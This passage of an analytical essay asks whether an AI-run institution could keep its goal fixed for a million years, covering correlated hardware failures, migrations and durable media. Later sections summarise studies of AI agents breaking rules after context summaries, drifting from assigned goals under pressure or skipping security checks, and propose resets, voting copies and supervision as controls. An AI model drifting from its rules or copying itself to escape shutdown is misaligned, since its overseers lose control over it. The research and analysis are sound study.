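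Checksums would have given no warning, because such drives work perfectly until the hour they fail. Installing the drives at the five sites a year apart is an easy remedy once somebody has thought of it. The defect then disables one site at a time, and the other four can restore that site.

Software spreads flaws faster than hardware does, since an operator can send the same update to every site in an afternoon. In February 2011, a bug in an update to Google's storage software made the mail of about 0.02% of Gmail users disappear. Google had kept copies in several data centres, but the bug affected more than one of them. Google restored the mail from tapes, which the update couldn't reach because they were offline. An institution can reduce this risk by updating one site and checking for problems before updating the next. This catches bugs that show up quickly, but firmware with the 40,000-hour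 defect would have passed a four-year trial.

Hardware can fail in batches. Rosenthal's blog post *Correlated Failures* (2021) reports that a group of more than 1,100 Seagate drives at the storage company Backblaze failed at a rate of 40% a year, and that a batch at Facebook failed at over 60% a year. He lists manufacturing defects, software bugs, rough handling by distributors and vibration among the causes.

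The best measurements of shared drive failures come from the Chinese company Alibaba. *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly a million solid-state drives of 11 models. About 13% of the failures were part of a group in the same server, and about 18% were part of a group in the same rack of servers. For some models, more than a third of the failures within a rack came less than a minute apart. Drives of the same model and age were especially likely to fail together.

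The researchers then simulated how well different kinds of redundancy would have protected the data. With three copies of everything, a data centre had a 10% chance of losing some data. When they made the failures independent and changed nothing else, the chance was zero. This is partly because simultaneous repairs compete for the same network and slow each other down while more drives are failing.

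Much of this clustering is local, and spreading the copies over several continents would remove that part. But drives of the same model and age can still fail together when they are far apart, as can machines that run the same software. *Correlated Failures* cites PlanetLab, a research network with machines at institutions around the world. Four times in the first half of 2004, more than 35 of these machines, about a fifth of the network, failed within a few minutes.

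Baker and colleagues put the effect into a formula. Let M be the average time before one copy fails, R the time needed to repair it, and n the number of copies. The average time until all the copies are bad is then roughly

M × (αM/R)ⁿ⁻¹.

The factor α is 1 if the copies are independent, and smaller if one failure makes the next come sooner. For a disk that fails every 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to repair, each extra independent copy makes the data last about four million times as long. At the lowest value of α that the researchers consider plausible, about 2 in a million, each extra copy makes the data last only about ten times as long. Every new copy still helps in their model, because there is a gap between one failure and the next. A single event that hits every copy leaves no gap, so the last column of the table stays at 69%.

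Baker and colleagues conclude that extra copies help little unless they are also more independent. They recommend keeping copies in different places, on different hardware and software, and under different administrators and organisations. An institution built for lock-in can vary the places, hardware and software, for example by buying drives from five factories and writing five versions of its storage software. It would need to do this, because *Keeping Bits Safe* reports that studies of file and storage systems found bugs capable of destroying data in every system they examined. The software that repairs copies can have such bugs too.

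The second part is much harder for such an institution, because it is a single organisation with a single goal, and copies of the same AI system would probably run all five sites. If that system misjudges which files are safe to delete, it will make the same mistake at every site. The institution could forbid any worker to touch more than one site and keep some copies of the files offline. It could also use several AI systems of different designs, but it would then have to align each of them with the goal separately, and a failure in any one might matter.

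An institution that ran the same software for ten thousand years should find most of the slow-acting bugs in the first few centuries and could fix them. It would lose this advantage each time new hardware forced it to rewrite the software.

### Volcanoes, asteroids and solar storms

Some natural events are too large for distance to protect against. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated humanity's natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. An institution with the same risk would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion.

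Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation of machines would be much hardier than a human one. Pandemics would not affect it. Supervolcanic eruptions and large asteroid impacts would kill people mainly by filling the air with dust, which would block sunlight for years and starve plants and then animals. Machines with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could keep running. A big enough object could melt the Earth's surface, but even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Much larger asteroids are much rarer, and a technically advanced institution could probably deflect them.

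This is persuasive for a million years. Nearly all of Ord's total comes from supervolcanoes, and his figure for asteroids and comets is about 1 in a million per century. If stored energy lets the institution survive the eruptions, impacts at that rate would leave it a 99% chance of lasting the million years. Over a billion years, the same rate would produce about ten fatal impacts, so the institution would have to deflect asteroids, build sites that could survive them, or move some of its copies into space.

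But Ord was estimating the danger to people, and machines have weaknesses that people lack. In March 1989, a solar storm shut down Quebec's power grid for about nine hours. A far stronger storm could damage grids on several continents within a day, and the five-site calculation leaves out this kind of event. Equipment that was switched off and disconnected would mostly be unharmed. An institution with local generators and spare transformers might suffer little damage if it had prepared in advance.

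One intact copy is also not enough for the institution to survive a disaster. If an eruption leaves a data centre intact but destroys the factories that make its chips, the centre will run only until its chips and spare parts are used up, so the institution has to rebuild the factories before then.

### Two hundred thousand migrations

Even without disasters, hardware wears out, and Finnveden's calculations assume a working civilisation that replaces it. A critic can fairly object that this assumes a large part of what the argument has to establish. Competent maintenance would make it easy to store a file for a million years, but it is hard to guarantee that the maintenance will continue for that long.

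Baker and colleagues give computer hardware a typical life of five years. At that rate, an institution would have to move its data and software to new hardware 200,000 times in a million years. Let q be the chance that a migration introduces a fatal error that nobody detects until the old system is gone. The chance that every migration succeeds is (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For a 99% chance of success, q can be at most 5 in 100 million. Hardware that lasted fifty years would raise this limit tenfold, to 5 in 10 million.

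Copying the bits is the easiest part of a migration, because comparing hashes will reveal a bad copy. The institution can also move one site at a time and keep the old machines until the new ones have passed their tests. Suppose five teams each moved one of the five sites with tools they had designed separately, and each team had a 3.5% chance of making a fatal mistake without noticing. All five would do so in the same migration only about 5 times in 100 million, so even rather careless teams would meet the target. If they all used the same tool and the same tests, the tool would have to be almost a million times as reliable as a team.

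The dangerous errors leave the bits intact. Baker and colleagues describe a large computer company that closed a research laboratory and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another laboratory. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody had documented their contents. By the time researchers wanted some of the data, no one could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much to index again. Encrypted files carry a similar risk, since losing one key makes every copy useless at once, wherever it is stored. In both cases a hash would match, and the loss would go unnoticed until someone tried to use the data.

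### What old weights need in order to run

Archivists call it software obsolescence when data survive but no available machine can interpret them or run the programs they need. Baker and colleagues give the example of photographs in a camera maker's proprietary format, which may become unreadable if the company closes or stops supporting the format.

The weights of a neural network are not much use on their own. To run the network, a machine also needs a description of its layers, how they connect, and how the file encodes each number. A language model also needs the table that divides text into the numbered pieces it was trained on. Without that table, engineers could not feed a question to even a perfectly preserved network. Finally, somebody has to write software that carries out the arithmetic on whatever processors exist at the time.

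One established way to keep old software running is emulation, in which a program on a new computer imitates the old one. In 1986 the BBC published the Domesday Project, a survey of British life, on laser discs that needed a particular microcomputer and player. Within about fifteen years few working players were left, and researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan rescued the material by writing an emulator.

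But emulators become obsolete too. Running each old emulator inside a newer one would slow the system down. If the institution added a layer every five years and each layer halved the speed, the twenty layers added over a century would make the system about a million times slower. It would do better to write a new emulator for each generation of hardware, working from a fixed description of the original machine. Around 2000, Raymond Lorie, a researcher at IBM, proposed that archives define an imaginary computer for this purpose, simple enough that engineers in any later century could build an emulator for it from the written description.

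Neural networks are better suited to migration than most software because their arithmetic is simple. Programmers have written complete programs for running small open language models in less than a thousand lines of code. The institution could store an exact mathematical description of the calculation, including the rules for rounding, together with millions of sample inputs and the original outputs. After each migration, it would run the samples and compare the answers bit for bit. This test covers only the network. The system also has databases, sensors, robots and communication links, and the institution can't keep all of these the same while the system's surroundings change. If the institution redesigned the AI itself, it could no longer use the old outputs to determine the right answers.

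An institution could avoid most obsolescence by refusing to change its hardware. Floppy disks disappeared because manufacturers found something better to sell, not out of physical necessity. A dominant institution without competitors could make the same chip and drive for a million years. It would still have to rebuild the factories from stored designs every few decades and accept the technological stagnation that makes lock-in so unattractive.

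### Storage media that need no servicing

A more durable medium would require fewer migrations, but manufacturers' claims about durability may be unreliable. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which CD-ROMs sold as reliable for decades, sometimes for 75 to 100 years, often lasted only two to five years.

Several newer media might last far longer. In 2016, researchers at the University of Southampton described a way to write data into quartz glass with a laser, and estimated that the data would last 13.8 billion years at 190 °C. The glass storage developed in Microsoft's Project Silica is meant to last 10,000 years or more. A group at ETH Zurich sealed DNA encoding digital files inside tiny glass beads, and estimated it would stay readable for more than a million years if frozen at −18 °C. All these figures are extrapolations. Researchers heat the material, measure how fast it decays over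 days or weeks, and calculate how slowly it would decay when cooler. This method is reasonable for a single known chemical process, but it can't reveal slower processes that nobody has thought of.

In *Keeping Bits Safe*, Rosenthal was sceptical of an earlier product of this kind, a synthetic stone DVD with a claimed life of 1,000 years. Storing a petabyte would have taken a stack of 200,000 discs, and he remarked that a lot can happen to a stack that size in a century. The objection is weaker for an AI system, because the weights of a trillion-parameter network would fit on about 400 discs, and the institution could afford to bury a set on every continent.

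Such discs would make a good reference copy, a stored original that the institution could use to check or restore later copies. A faulty update can't alter glass in a vault. A reference copy also makes the requirement for migrations less severe, because the institution can recover from a bad migration if somebody notices the problem and can still read the glass. The institution could engrave instructions for reading the discs on the outside, in words and pictures. GitHub, a company that hosts software, similarly included a guide for future readers when it stored a large collection of public code on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard in 2020.

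A glass disc can only preserve the original system through a long interruption so that a later group can restart it. If the institution has collapsed, whoever finds the disc will decide whether to run it, and by then the ban may have gone unenforced for centuries. A durable medium therefore serves lock-in as a backup for an institution that already keeps its machines running.

### What AI developers promise today

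Current practice is at a very early stage. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

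The promise lasts only as long as the company does. Baker and colleagues count the end of the organisation and changes in its mission among the main threats to stored data, and they regard lack of money as the greatest. A dominant institution would have plenty of money. Premises 5 and 6 concern whether it would keep its mission.

Anthropic also distinguishes between keeping a model and running it. It retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still reach that model, which was retired in January 2026, but the company does not promise this for every future model.

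A commenter on the same post by Mowshowitz suggested restarting retired models from time to time, and noted that this would cost more if the software they depend on was hard to reinstall. The commenter suggested this for the models' sake, but it is also good archival practice. A model that nobody has started for ten years may have stopped working at any point in that time. Yearly restarts would let people find the problem while those who remember the old software are still around to fix it.

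Durable copies protect an AI system from accidents, but they also make a bad system harder to get rid of. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that Anthropic has to quickly shut down a model with dangerous abilities. Keeping the model's weights could then be reckless, because someone might steal them or the AI might copy itself elsewhere. He concludes that in this case the company should break its promise to preserve them.

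### Workers who maintain their own machines

Finnveden and colleagues answer the maintenance objection by pointing out that people already mine ore, run power stations and build computers on a large scale. They argue that AGI workers could do these jobs at least as well, and so supply everything the institution needs. Finnveden added that every essential part of this civilisation could run on error-corrected hardware.

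The workers and the computers can keep each other running as long as repairs keep ahead of damage. Human societies have relied on similar circular dependence for thousands of years, since farmers need tools and toolmakers need food. Gács's row of noisy cells shows that self-repair can work even when every part is unreliable, but his cells never wear out or run out of materials. Nobody has proved anything comparable for an economy of mines and factories.

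An economy of this kind may be unable to restart once it has stopped everywhere. Power grids have the same problem on a smaller scale. Most large power stations need electricity to start up, so grid operators keep a few that can start without outside power after a complete blackout. The institution would similarly need several sites with both stores of fuel and chips and enough local industry to make more before the stores ran out.

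Making replacement hardware independently in each region is a much larger demand than building data centres on five continents. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The data centres would all still depend on it, so the loss of its factories would be a common-cause failure. The institution could instead settle for older, simpler chips that each region could make for itself. These would be slower and use more power, which matters little to an institution without rivals. It seems feasible for a world government to build several self-sufficient industrial regions, though nobody has yet built one that runs without people.

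The reasoning is circular if someone cites the workers' reliability to show that the hardware will survive, and then cites the hardware's survival to show that the workers will stay reliable. Intact hardware guarantees only that the workers' programs run correctly. To maintain the mines, factories and archives for a million years, the workers must also keep pursuing the institution's goal, and premise 5 is the claim that they will. The reply therefore makes premise 4 depend on premise 5, so the two are not separate safeguards. If the workers at every site started from the same weights and came to neglect their duties for the same reason, maintenance would stop at all the sites together, however far apart they were.

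## Why intact data does not guarantee an unchanged goal

Finnveden and colleagues concede that the institution's goal could change even if its files match their hashes, its chips calculate correctly and its factories keep supplying new ones. Error correction guarantees that a machine stores data and runs programs correctly, but some changes come from running the right program on the right data. For example, an AI inspector might read a persuasive report, revise its view of which laboratories matter, and begin to ignore some of them. Checksums would not detect this change because no error would have occurred.

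They think such drift may be exceptionally rare, and they know of no credible objection to total stability. But they say they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift.

### Bits, behaviour, goal and application

When people say that an AI system has stayed the same, they may mean any of four things:

- **Bits:** the stored weights match the reference copy.
- **Behaviour on a given input:** the system still gives the answer it gave at the founding when it receives exactly the same input.
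- **Goal:** the system still picks actions that are good at achieving what it originally pursued.
- **Application:** the goal still has the same implications for particular cases, such as whether some new device counts as a weapon.

Identical bits produce identical behaviour if the machine does its arithmetic the same way each time and the input really is identical. For a working agent, the input almost never is. Let w be the weights, mₜ the agent's memory and instructions at step t, and oₜ what it observes at that step. Its action and its next memory are then

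aₜ = f(w, mₜ, oₜ) and mₜ₊₁ = g(w, mₜ, oₜ).

Error correction protects w and ensures that the machine computes f and g correctly, but it does not limit how m can change. After a thousand years, the agent would have its original weights and a memory its founders never saw, and its actions would depend on both.

The founders wouldn't want the system's behaviour to stay fixed, because inspectors have to keep up with new ways to hide weapons. The bits don't have to stay the same either, since a retrained system with entirely different weights might enforce the same ban.

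Goals are also harder to check than bits or behaviour, which is a problem for premise 1. The founders can verify the stored bits and a sample of the behaviour, but they have to infer the goal. A system that wants there to be no weapons will act like one that wants inspection reports to show none, as long as the reports are accurate. The founders could ask both systems a million questions without noticing a difference.

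### Goals in a file and goals spread through a mind

How much learning threatens the goal depends on where the system stores the goal. It may be stored separately from what the system learns, for example as a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome. Learning then changes the system's beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, but not the scores. When a reader asked about this design, Finnveden agreed that the founders could stabilise such a goal by storing it in a file with enough redundancy and error correction. Most of the discussion of goal stability in *AGI and Lock-in* would then be unnecessary.

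He added that he had mostly imagined a different design while writing, in which the system's values are a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought distributed across the whole mind, as they seem to be in humans. No single part of the system is the goal, so nobody can store the goal separately and keep it fixed while the rest goes on learning. The founders can store the entire mind, but a copy's values may change once it starts to learn.

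Today's language models are closer to the distributed design. Their developers don't write a scoring formula, and nobody can identify the weights that hold a model's values. But engineers can separate some kinds of content. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a large model new things. When the updates went into one set of adjustments that acted on every input, a measure of unwanted drift on mathematics rose from 45% to 97%. When they went into a separate lookup table, seven tasks changed only 0.21% of the table, and engineers could inspect or undo the changes without touching the main network. The experiment concerned abilities rather than goals, but it suggests that separating fixed parts from changeable ones is practical in a large network.

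Storing the goal in a separate file makes premise 5 easier to satisfy but premise 1 harder, because someone has to write a formula for "weapon of mass destruction" that still gives the right answer when a capable system pursues it relentlessly. A distributed mind can learn the concept from examples, and it can apply it to unforeseen cases because its values are connected to everything else it knows.

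The goal can also change while the file stays intact. What the word "weapon" in the file refers to, for example, depends on concepts in the part of the system that learns. If those concepts shift, the goal shifts too.

Finnveden and colleagues have a reasonable reply about distributed values. Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could leave out most of these causes. But nobody yet has that understanding, and any useful inspector would still need new information, which could change its goals.

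### Frozen weights and changing memories

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Most agents built on language models already have fixed weights, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). In the system it describes, the agent writes what it learns into an external memory and consults that memory on later tasks, so its behaviour changes as the memory changes.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that an AI agent can start breaking a rule after software summarizes the record of its earlier work. In the experiment, an agent received a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, and then worked through a long series of harmless tasks. When the record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The agent then received a request that the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke the rule when it was still in view. After a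 single summary, they broke it in 30% of trials, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 59%.

The summaries had often dropped the rule. Three AI judges examined 81 of the trials and found that agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 40% of those it dropped. The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from another model's.

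Violations of arbitrary company rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of safety norms that models tend to learn in training, such as not destroying a live database, rose by only 6. This makes lock-in slightly more feasible, since founders could train the goal into the weights. Chen's remedy was to restore the rule word for word after every summary, which added only about 47 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and brought violations back to zero.

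An institution could therefore easily protect the wording of its goal, but it can't freeze the rest of the agent's memory without making the agent useless. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising changes the meaning of what an agent has stored. An inspector's note that a site may deserve a second visit could lose the "may" in one summary and the reason for the visit in the next. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes, among other problems, an agent that keeps reusing a procedure after the situation it suited has changed.

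*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how slanted memories affected agents' use of software tools. In every model, these memories pushed some important settings towards worse values, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were slanted.

Undoing a change may not undo its effects. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers altered two agents, let them accumulate 50 memories, and then reversed the alteration without clearing the memories. After the reversal, the agents' responses were still about 98% as far from those of the unaltered agents as before, by one measure of wording. The remaining memories could explain this, but so could the way the researchers measured the difference, so the evidence is weak.

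Even the software around a model affects the priorities it shows. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and found very different priorities in the two forms. A reference copy that contains only the weights therefore leaves out part of what determines the system's values, so the founders would need to store the whole agent, including its instructions, tools and initial memory.

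### Old words and new cases

A law can change in effect even when its text stays intact. Under Article IV of the US Constitution, the federal government must protect the states "against domestic Violence". In 1787 that meant riots and uprisings, but most people today would take it to mean abuse within a household. Perfect error correction would not have detected this change, because the words stayed the same. Lawyers can still recover the old meaning from other documents of the period, and a stored mind would do this better because it would preserve the founders' vocabulary together with their text.

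Knowing what the words meant doesn't settle every case, however. The Fourth Amendment, in force since 1791, forbids unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search. In 1967 it rejected that reasoning and held that secretly recording a man's calls from a public phone booth was one. The judges in both cases understood eighteenth-century English. But the telephone had made it possible to learn people's secrets without entering their property. The two had gone together before, so the drafters had never had to say which of them they cared about.

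An order to preserve democracy could run into the same difficulty. Suppose most citizens are one day digital minds, and one of them makes a million copies of herself the night before an election. If every copy has a vote, elections go to whoever can afford the most computers. If the copies share one vote, minds that go on to live separate lives for decades have a single ballot between them. Once voters can be copied, giving each mind an equal say conflicts with preventing anyone from buying an election, although the two aims are compatible among people who can't be copied.

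The institution can start the founders' stored minds and ask them, but the founders had no opinion on the matter at the time, so there is no original answer for the new one to match. A defender of lock-in can fairly reply that the founders would be content with whatever their stored minds decided after hearing the facts. But this makes the goal much more open-ended, because the founders have then locked in who decides rather than a particular decision. The problem matters less for a goal such as the weapons ban, which can tolerate some odd rulings in borderline cases.

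### When the concepts themselves are replaced

An agent may also discover that the things its goal refers to don't exist. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the classic account, describes what happens when an agent replaces its ontology (the set of objects and states it uses to model the world) and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Every bit of the goal is intact, but the agent can't tell which states satisfy it.

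De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal. For each state s in the new model, the agent works out a probability φ(o|s) that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. If the old goal gave o the score U₀(o), the new score is the weighted average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U₀(o).

To choose φ, the agent looks for translations between the two models, in both directions, that make each model match the other as closely as possible in what actions lead to and what the agent will see.

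He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten attempted translations matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one. It gave the right-hand end a score of 1 and every other square 0, as common sense would suggest.

The result is less obvious with a different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third square from the left. In the four-square corridor, that square is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. With five squares, those descriptions refer to different squares. De Blanc's translation gives the fourth square a score of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would walk to the fourth. That may be sensible, but the original goal didn't require it, and someone reading the goal literally would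 have stopped at the third.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models. The method also produced several different solutions depending on where the search began. Finnveden and colleagues regard changes in the concepts behind a goal as an especially difficult source of drift.

Human experience is more reassuring. People still wanted to heat their houses after physicists replaced their model of the atom. A new theory has to reproduce what the old one got right, so everyday concepts usually survive as good approximations. A goal such as preventing the destruction of cities depends mostly on these concepts. Goals that depend on ideas like "person" or "death" are at greater risk of changing, because future technology might split those ideas into several, as copying does with "voter".

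### What counts as an error

A machine can repair a flipped bit because a bit is wrong exactly when it differs from the one the founders stored. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* cautions that correcting a mistake in thought requires a definition of a mistake. The founders stored no ruling on digital voters, so the machine can't check its reasoning on that question the way it checks a bit.

Geoffrey Irving argues in his post that errors are often easy to recognise. He also suggests that a mind that has reached a conclusion by intuition can replay its reasoning and make it more rigorous until the remaining errors are easy to find. An institution could do this before every important ruling, and would probably catch rulings that contradicted its principles. It would be less likely to catch a gradual change in the principles. Irving remarks that when people don't notice a mistake quickly, they may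 reinforce it for years or decades.

Finnveden and colleagues try to distinguish drift from a proper response to new facts. They think the distinction depends on the goal, but they offer three grounds for suspecting drift. The system's new wishes might plainly contradict values the original had stated clearly. A less-informed copy of the system might hear an honest summary of those wishes and be confident that they broke a rule it never wanted broken. Or the system's conclusions might depend on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

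These tests would catch many errors, but each has a weakness. Clear statements cover only what the founders thought to state. A less-informed copy may reject a sound conclusion because it lacks the facts, as a drafter from 1791 might have refused to believe that someone could search a house from the street. If the answer does depend on the order of the arguments, the original goal may not determine an answer at all. The institution can still adopt one, but that adds to the goal instead of restoring it.

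Remmelt Ellen, who helps to run the research programme AI Safety Camp, disputes a claim that an aligned AI could equip its successor with enough error-correcting codes to remain practically uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. Drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, he objects that correcting errors at one level of a system is little evidence that the next level up is free of them. Engineers use spare copies against flipped bits, checksums against damaged network traffic, and scans for known viruses against malicious programs. None of these methods reveals whether a neural network has learned to misbehave on some rare input. Each higher level brings new kinds of error, and it becomes harder to define what counts as one.

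Ellen is right on this point, as Finnveden and colleagues' concession implies. Ellen then makes the much stronger claim that no AI system could ever detect and correct all the side effects of its own parts. He argues that it takes several circuits to monitor the effects of one, that those circuits have effects of their own, and that a small effect may grow into a large one during the time checking takes.

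Ellen's opponent answered that an aligned AI in full control of the world would foresee such problems and avoid them, but this assumes the ability Ellen disputes. A better reply is that control doesn't require tracking everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by measuring the temperature, without tracking individual air molecules. The institution likewise needs to notice only side effects that would change its goal or end its power. So Ellen's argument doesn't show that a stable goal is impossible. But the institution would need to measure its AI system's goal, and nobody has yet built a reliable tool for doing that.

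Reliability at the lower levels also helps more than Ellen acknowledges. A machine that computes exactly can run the same mind twice from the same starting point, changing one thing the second time, and compare the results, which no human institution can do with its officials.

### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure how well today's systems keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agents then faced pressure to pursue the other goal. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were doing better, or receive emails from worried pension trustees, but no message contained an instruction to change its goal.

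The test ran for 30 simulated quarters, with four models and 20 runs per condition. Drift was scored from 0 to 1, where 0 meant the model invested as it did without pressure. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. When the instructions told the agent to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other, drift under pressure fell sharply.

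In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Most did worse the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong purchase in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell all the polluting shares it already held.

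Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, the agents increasingly failed to return to the task. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

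Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. These showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, unlike GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. They then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with the full record of its decisions. Several models that had been steady on their own continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, and in the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

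Many of the models that failed had identified the right goal. They put new money into the correct shares but did not sell the old ones, which could reflect a lack of competence rather than a changed goal. The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, an emergency room where agents had to rank insured patients first, and most models recovered there. The result still matters for a long-lived institution because even a new, intact copy of an AI system would have to read its predecessor's records to do its job.

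In another experiment, the direction of drift depended on what the models had learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 12 programming tasks in a row, with one rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to save time. It complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it almost never broke it. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted away from protecting privacy, so models do not always drift towards caution.

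These results are less damaging to premise 5 than they may look. All three studies put the goal in the agent's instructions, whereas the founders of a lasting institution would probably train it into the weights. Saebo and colleagues' findings suggest that trained values can be stronger than instructions, which would help the founders, as would the durability of trained safety norms in Chen's experiment. Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals acquired in training. The studies also gave agents artificially simple choices and put them under more pressure than most agents would face.

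But *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists goal drift among the failures of long tasks and describes training a separate AI system to watch for it.

### From short runs to a million years

Short tests are useful for showing that failures are possible and for comparing designs. They have shown that an agent can abandon its instructions while its weights stay the same. Newer models resist direct pressure much better than those of 2024.

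Tests are much better at showing that something can go wrong than at showing that it will not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, but if the runs were alike and independent, a failure rate as high as 1.2% per run would still produce that result one time in 20. At that rate, the chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure would be about 6 in a million. More testing can rule out smaller failure rates, and an institution with millions of AI systems could do a great deal of it.

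However, running more copies doesn't show how an agent behaves after working for longer. A million agents that each work for a year provide a million years of experience, but none of it shows what happens to an agent in its second year, when its memory is fuller and its habits are older. Simulated time doesn't help either. The 30 quarters in the fund experiment represent seven and a half years but contain only as much experience as the agent can read in one sitting. The institution could replace each system before it had worked for longer than its engineers had tested, but this would help only if the records passed to the replacement didn't carry over the drift.

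## Resets, votes and supervision as protection against goal drift

A machine protects a bit by keeping several copies, comparing them and restoring any that differ. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution protect its judgements similarly. It would put hard questions to several copies of an AI system that had not yet had a chance to drift, and have other copies check the answers. It would also regularly reset its workers to an earlier, tested state. They think it more likely than not that an institution could use such methods to practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to remove.

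### A hard case in the year 400,000

Suppose that engineers in the year 400,000 ask for permission to build a fleet of spacecraft that can push asteroids off course. The fleet would protect the Earth from impacts, but it could also steer an asteroid into a city. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction, but its founders never discussed a fleet like this.

The institution starts, say, nine instances of the original judge from the reference copy. The judge may be an emulation of one of the founders or an AI system trained to interpret the treaty. The new instances have not spent 400,000 years hearing other cases, so those cases can't have changed their views.

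The judge also knows nothing about events since the founding, so someone has to brief it. Finnveden and colleagues would tell it only what it needs for the case, because anything it learns might change its values. Some copies would hear first about the asteroids the fleet could stop, and others about the cities it could destroy. If the copies reach different verdicts, the answer depends on the order of the briefing, which the judges themselves would call irrelevant.

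The copies then compare their reasoning, and can advise on how to brief further copies, before they vote. There are too many ways to regulate a fleet to vote on each one, so one or a few copies draft a plan and a majority must approve it as safe, even if it is not the best plan possible. Finnveden and colleagues compare this to the rule in some militaries that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

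Suppose the judges allow the fleet on condition that five separate sites approve every manoeuvre. Copies that know less about the case then review the ruling. Other AI systems of limited ability could search for an accurate summary of the ruling that would make a less-informed copy reject it. If they find none, the ruling goes to the inspectors.

The briefing seems to be the weakest step. A judge from the founding can't read the records of the year 400,000, so later systems have to select and translate them, and those systems may have drifted. In Chen's experiment, agents broke rules that a summary had left out. A briefing that omitted one of the fleet's abilities could mislead all nine copies in the same way, whatever order they heard it in. The briefing also gets longer as the world changes. The judge might need a few days of reading in year 50, but by the year 400,000 it might have to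 learn several new sciences, and learning that much takes it out of its tested state.

### Workers and their interpreters

Thousands of inspectors now have to apply the ruling. They could each hold the founders' goal and work out what it implies, or they could defer to a central interpreter, such as the panel of judges. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour the central interpreter for a complex goal. The institution can then put a lot of effort into getting each interpretation right. Supervisors can check whether an inspector correctly predicts what the judges would say, because that question has a definite answer. They can check separately whether the inspector is trying to act on that prediction. An inspector that wants to do what the judges want will also ask them when it is unsure. If every region interpreted the treaty for itself, the regions might slowly develop different values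 and come into conflict.

With only one central interpreter, an error in a ruling would reach every inspector. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose having several interpreters, which would have to settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. Messages to colonies around other stars would take years, so each colony would need its own interpreters.

Resets limit how long any one worker can drift. Suppose each of a million inspectors has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of drifting. Without resets, about 63% of them would have drifted after 274 years. If the institution resets each inspector every 30 days, the average inspector was last reset 15 days ago, and at any time only about 150 of the million have drifted since their last reset.

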